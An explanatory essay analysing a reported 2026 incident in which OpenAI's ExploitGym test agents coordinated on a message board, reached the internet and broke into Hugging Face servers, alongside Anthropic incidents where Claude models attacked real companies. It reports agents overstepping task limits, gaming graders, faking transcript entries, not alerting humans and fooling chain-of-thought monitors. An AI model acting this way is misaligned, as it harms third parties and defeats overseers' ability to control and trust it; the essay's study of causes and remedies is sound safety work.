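OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks for measuring how well AI models can attack software. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. It ran the models without the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure their full abilities.

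Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. They left notes for one another on an internal service they all used to install software, and found a way through it to the internet.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. METR counted about 1,200 on the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

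| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices the notes and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security alert goes off; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents overload the shared service; OpenAI finds that they have taken it over, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
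| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed login credentials for Hugging Face and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–21 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face and then the public |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last running version of the research model |

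The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited, but could have been much worse if agents had behaved similarly in a hospital or power grid.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the agents could have passed days earlier.

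### Gaps in the record

METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and agreed with the company on seven questions to answer. The questions did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or how OpenAI responded. OpenAI also removed some details about how it trained and used the research model, and METR could not run that model itself.

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. The researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

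*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) points out that neither investigation examines whether OpenAI was negligent. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries that may address that question.

### What the agents wanted and what they could do

People who see advanced AI as an agent with its own aims can find support in OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI attributes the break-in largely to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. During training, some agents had been rewarded for cheating by tampering with their surroundings, and such behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model. OpenAI also describes an "ecosystem of misalignment" on the message board, in which some agents stopped working on their own tasks and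 gathered access and credentials for the group, much as the thesis of instrumental convergence would predict. The most important evidence for this reading is the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working out what to do. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. The remedy is to change what training rewards, and OpenAI is now rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

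Some commentators think OpenAI still understates the problem. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the company treats it as mostly prosaic. Leech and Fraser call the incident the most severe example of misalignment so far and say that about two thirds of new attackers were seeking power. That figure comes from METR's analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 66 of which showed a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. But 97 of the 100 wanted information about the grader or access to it, so most of the 66 must have had a test-related use for power. This fits instrumental convergence, but it is not evidence that the agents valued power for its own sake.

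In the capability-threshold model, the incident happened mainly because the agents had become able to do something OpenAI was not prepared for. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. The strongest evidence is that the agents discovered previously unknown flaws and, in under 13 hours, went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access in several. The remedy is stronger precautions for more capable models. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of chains of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing.

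This incident also exposes two weaknesses in thresholds. First, the damage happened while OpenAI was measuring the ability, so safeguards that started only after a model failed the test would have come too late. Second, a threshold based on one agent's score would have underestimated what hundreds could do together. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

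### Layers, controls and deadlines

Someone using the Swiss cheese model would ask why every safeguard failed. OpenAI's technical report partly takes this approach, recommending several overlapping, independent controls. The shared software service shows why independence matters, because weaknesses in that one service let the agents both contact each other and reach the internet, undermining two kinds of isolation. OpenAI also had monitors that read chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is the best evidence for the Swiss cheese reading, although the estimate may benefit from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its monitoring while studying the incident. An extra alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they had decided that an alert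 did not require them to stop the test.

Leveson's STAMP model would direct attention to that decision. In an illustrative reading based on OpenAI's timeline, the controllers are the staff who could stop or restart the tests. They did not stop the test on 27 June, restarted testing too early on 7 July, and began shutting it down on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The cause is a faulty process model, because they treated the trouble as a security fault in one service. One team had seen the message board in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. Rebuilding the service then erased the board, along with evidence that might have corrected their view. The decisive evidence would be a record of what each person knew at each decision.

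The remedy is better feedback and clearer authority. OpenAI plans to specify which behaviour staff must report, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company also changed its own model of the break-in, which it first saw mainly as a security issue and later as a result of misalignment.

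Booth reports that observers called the incident the first real-world case of loss of control. It clearly was one in Leveson's sense, because the system left its safe limits. The description is less accurate in the sense used in AI policy, because OpenAI was able to stop the agents once it decided to.

Researchers who study organisations would ask why the staff let the tests continue. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first warning signs on 26 May to the final shutdown, and treat the incident as a series of conventional failures for which OpenAI can be held accountable. They see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report that found more direct evidence of pressure. According to the report, two employees emailed executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its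 newest models properly during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The remedies on this reading include legal liability and protection for employees who raise concerns.

These events closely resemble the Challenger disaster, though the comparison is only an illustration. OpenAI staff noticed agents breaking the rules in May, June and early July, and the work continued each time. Each harmless outcome may have made the next warning seem less urgent. However, the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so pressure to meet a release date can't fully explain why OpenAI kept testing it. Investigators would need to know whether the people who made the decisions on 27 June and 7 July were under pressure to finish quickly.

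### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems. All four occurred during security exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so it did not have to break out of the test environment. Each copy worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

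The models responded to this mistake differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was in a complete copy of the internet, and stopped when it later discovered its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 systems installed the software. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

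In July, Anthropic had taken such statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind partly because of an experiment in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It found no attempts by the models to hide what they had done, no coordination with other agents and no goals beyond the exercises.

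These findings support a different mix of explanations from the Hugging Face case. Failed layers explain how Claude reached the internet, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. One partner built all four, which made that supplier a shared weakness. Increased ability is a less convincing explanation, because the connection was already open and the earliest incident, in January, involved an early version of an older model. The agent model still helps explain what Claude did once it was online, but only in a limited form, since Claude was pursuing its assigned task, though too recklessly.

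Isolation would not have prevented a related case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions, so a configuration error can't explain them.

The assessment also reveals a weakness in monitoring. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the old transcripts, those that review a model's chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the exercise was simulated. The same bad argument led to both the model's misjudgement and the monitors' failure to catch it. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably, so a company would have good reason to use both kinds.

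### Where the remedies conflict

All five models support isolating tests more strictly, monitoring them and giving someone clear authority to stop them. An engineer who doubts that AI systems have aims and someone who expects them to seek power could therefore both agree with much of OpenAI's plan.

The conceptual models lead to different conclusions about whether to test an AI system with its safeguards on. A company that relies on layers of defence wants them on, but one that relies on capability thresholds wants them off, because a system that refuses to attack anything will seem less capable than it is. OpenAI could resolve part of this conflict by turning off the filters that block dangerous requests while keeping the monitors and the isolation. It could not keep every other safeguard, because instructions that discourage a system from exploring its surroundings might also affect its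 score.

Impossible tasks cause another disagreement. They made up 22% of ExploitGym, if all 198 unsolved tasks were impossible, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than any other:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times

Someone who blames the design of the test would remove tasks that a model cannot complete honestly, while someone worried about the agents' aims would keep some, in a secure setting, to find out what a model does when given them. Anthropic has added an exercise like this to its pre-release tests.

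The language is also disputed. If investigators describe the agents as misaligned, they may find faults in training that a review of management would miss. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that the company can use the same description as a defence. Misalignment does not excuse a company that knew about it, and the decision by OpenAI's staff to continue the tests looks worse if they had good reason to expect the agents to break the rules.

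### Facts that discriminate between the models

The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, so following instructions does not fully explain their behavior. Looking for the answers does not fully explain it either, since they already had a way to produce the flags. OpenAI says agents were trying to find solutions online, while METR found that learning about the grader was a more important motive. The remedy depends on the motive, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that want to deceive the grader.

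The evidence on concealment is mixed. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% faked some entries, apparently as small tests. Their written reasoning was about fooling the automatic grader and very rarely about hiding from people. This counts against the idea that they were secretly plotting against OpenAI, but only if the reasoning was honest and GPT-5.6 Sol summarised it fairly. The two investigations are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR found faked entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it.

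Experiments that change one factor at a time are more informative. The situation mattered a great deal when OpenAI tested models in ExploitGym. They could become more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they had the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. The model mattered too when Anthropic tried different ones in a recreation of one of its incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These results come from different tests, so comparing their sizes would not show whether the situation or the model matters more.

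Similar evidence could weaken each of the five readings of the Hugging Face incident.

| Reading | Finding that would weaken it |
|---|---|
| An agent with its own aims | Models with very different training do the same thing in the same situation |
| A capability threshold | Much weaker models could have carried out the attack |
| Failed layers | Agents still get out when independent safeguards are all in place |
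| An inadequate control structure | Staff who knew everything about the message board would still have let the test run |
| An organisation under pressure | Staff with no deadline make the same decisions |

More than one explanation can pass these tests. The break-in may have required agents willing to attack, a way out, and staff who let the agents' test continue, in which case removing any one of the three would have prevented it. People who accept this can still disagree about the next incident. If agents get better at finding ways out, improving their aims will matter more, but if companies keep ignoring alerts, even weak agents will cause trouble.

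Researchers can test the first three readings by rerunning the AI models under different conditions. The other two depend on what people at OpenAI knew and why they acted as they did, which reruns can't show. The causes investigators find will therefore depend partly on what they ask. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the most serious incidents, with the agents' "motives" as a central question. Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to start with the decisions of the people in charge. The agents' transcripts would do little to explain the decision to resume testing on 7 July without the messages and meeting notes of the people who approved it.
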